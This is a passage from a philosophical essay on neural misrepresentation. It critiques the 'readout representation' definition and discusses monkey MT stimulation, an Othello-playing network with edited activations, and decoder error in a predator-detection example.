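Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose a definition that is meant to accommodate illusions and dreams without any appeal to history. They argue that neuroscientists usually treat a pattern of activity as a representation of the stimulus that caused it, which leaves no way for the pattern to be wrong. Their alternative has two parts:

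- A readout is a procedure that takes a pattern of activity and returns a signal, such as the name of an object. A pattern represents whatever signal the readout returns.
- A reference mapping assigns the true signal to each stimulus. A pattern misrepresents if the readout returns something different from the true signal.

They also require the system to be able to get at least two different signals right, which excludes trivial cases such as a readout that always returns "dog".

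Their first example is someone who sees a rope and reports a snake. The readout is the person's report and the true signal is "rope", so the visual activity misrepresents the rope as a snake. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, works the same way. The true signal is "no difference", and the person reports a difference.

The definition can describe these errors because it provides both a content and a standard to compare it with, but the researcher chooses both. A neuron that fires at a socket misrepresents it if the reference mapping for the socket is "not a face", but not if the mapping is "face or socket". The disjunction problem therefore remains as the problem of choosing the mapping.

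The choice of readout matters just as much. In their experiments on artificial networks, Onoo and colleagues search for the input whose activity best matches a given pattern, rather than using reports. Suppose a network labels a picture of a rope as a snake, but its activity in one layer still identifies the picture exactly. The layer correctly represents the rope picture if the readout is the search, but misrepresents it if the readout is the network's label. Both conclusions follow from the definition, and neither shows whether the error arose in that layer or at a later stage.

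Dreams cause a different problem. When a sleeper dreams of a dog, a readout of the brain activity would return "dog", while the reference mapping returns "no stimulus". The two signals differ, and the system satisfies the extra condition when the person is awake, so the dream is a misrepresentation under the definition. Onoo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the activity represents the dog and is "not a misrepresentation in the strict sense".

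The conclusion of Readout Representation is more sensible than its definition. A dreamer lying still in bed usually isn't wrong about her bedroom, but a sleepwalker who steps around a dog that isn't there is. Telling these cases apart requires asking whether the state is guiding her behaviour towards her actual surroundings, and the definition doesn't include any condition about use. An experimenter can apply a readout to the face neuron with the severed axon, and the neuron will then count as misrepresenting one house in ten. Readout Representation therefore shows that a theory can allow for error while remaining close to the thin sense. The error it allows is relative to a researcher's question, whereas the thick sense requires error by the system.

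### Wrong states in a monkey and a network

Newsome and colleagues' stimulation of area MT is good evidence that a brain state can be wrong and that behaviour follows it. At one site, the current affected the monkey's judgements as much as having another 20.1% of the dots move together in the neurons' preferred direction. If those neurons preferred upward motion and 5% of the dots were moving down together, the monkey would judge the display as if 15.1% were moving up. If its threshold was near the 6.1% that the team measured in another set of experiments, it would answer "up" on most of these trials and not receive its drink.

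The monkey's mistake came from the state rather than the dots, which were the same whether or not the current was on. The standard of error is also in little dispute, since the monkey had learned to report where the dots were going. "Up" might mean "dots going up" or "more light going up on this part of the retina", but the answer is wrong on either reading, so we can call it a mistake without settling the kind of question that divides Millikan and Neander.

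Experiments on faces are less complete. Baker and colleagues cite work in which electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area produced face-like percepts where there was no face, but this evidence again rests on what people said they saw. The frogs with thalamic damage often behave wrongly, but the damage might have removed inhibition of striking without changing what any visual signal stood for.

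The best case for artificial networks is again Othello, where edits changed the board recorded in a network's activations and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The altered board was clearly wrong, because the list of moves given to the network determines the real one. Half of the altered boards cannot be reached in any legal game, so no input could have caused the activation patterns for them, and the content of those patterns cannot be whatever usually causes the whole pattern. The content can come from the parts, since what is on each square correlates with a direction in the activations during ordinary play. The thin theorist can accept this but will have more trouble explaining what makes the combined pattern false.

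Researchers caused the errors in both experiments, so one could object that the results show only how a system behaves under interference. Ordinary errors are harder to study because nobody knows in advance when they will occur. Chance fluctuations in MT neurons correlate weakly with the monkey's choices, as one would expect if ordinary mistakes arose in a similar way to the induced ones, though feedback could also explain the correlation. In the Othello network, a researcher could take the few squares that a probe misreads and check, without editing anything, whether the network's next prediction fits the real board, which would mean the probe was wrong, or the probe's reading, which would mean the network was wrong.

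### Noise and decoder error as substitutes

Someone who uses the thin sense can reply that none of this requires a concept of misrepresentation. When the face neuron fires at a house, noise explains the firing, which leads both the decoder and the monkey to make errors. This explains everything that happened without saying that the neuron was wrong about anything, and for a neuron with a single effect, it leaves out nothing an experimenter would need.

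Errors can also occur without random variation. A socket may trigger the neuron every time, and prism glasses shift every reach. Conversely, a state can be very noisy without being wrong. Onoo and colleagues added noise to the activity of an image-recognition network until the disturbed patterns in its lower layers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the original patterns. They could still reconstruct the input images from the disturbed patterns, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the reconstructions and the originals. By their readout, the disturbed patterns still represented the same picture.

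Decoder error is a better substitute, but it can count the wrong trials as errors. Baker and colleagues observe that a predator detector may serve an animal best if it often gives false alarms, since fleeing from nothing does far less harm than failing to flee from a predator. Suppose an animal sees 1,000 dark shapes, of which 10 are predators. A cell fires at all 10 and at 99 of the harmless shapes, and the animal flees each time. We would naturally say that the cell was wrong 99 times.

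A decoder that outputs "predator" whenever the cell fires makes the same 99 errors. One that never outputs "predator" makes only 10, so a researcher who fits a decoder for accuracy will get the second. Its errors are the 10 occasions when the animal was right to flee, and it is scored as correct on all 99 false alarms.

The thin theorist can get the right verdict in each case. She can penalize the decoder more for missing a predator than for a false alarm, keep the decoder she fitted before the woman put on the prism glasses, and insist on the label "face" for the response to the sockets. But the penalty comes from what matters to the animal, the old decoder stands in for how the woman's arm still responds to her visual state, and the label comes from what the response is for. With these additions, decoder error is equivalent to misrepresentation in these cases because it now depends on the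 assumptions about use and purpose that the thin sense was meant to avoid.

If she refuses to make the repairs, she can still compare how much information two layers carry, build an implant, find out whether a region distinguishes faces from houses, or trace the causes of a particular wrong action. But she can no longer distinguish between a system that lacks information, one that has it and misuses it, and one whose state stands for something that isn't there. A patient who reaches the wrong way might be unable to see the object, might see it in the right place but have a badly controlled arm, or might see it on the wrong side. These cases call for different experiments and could call for different treatments.
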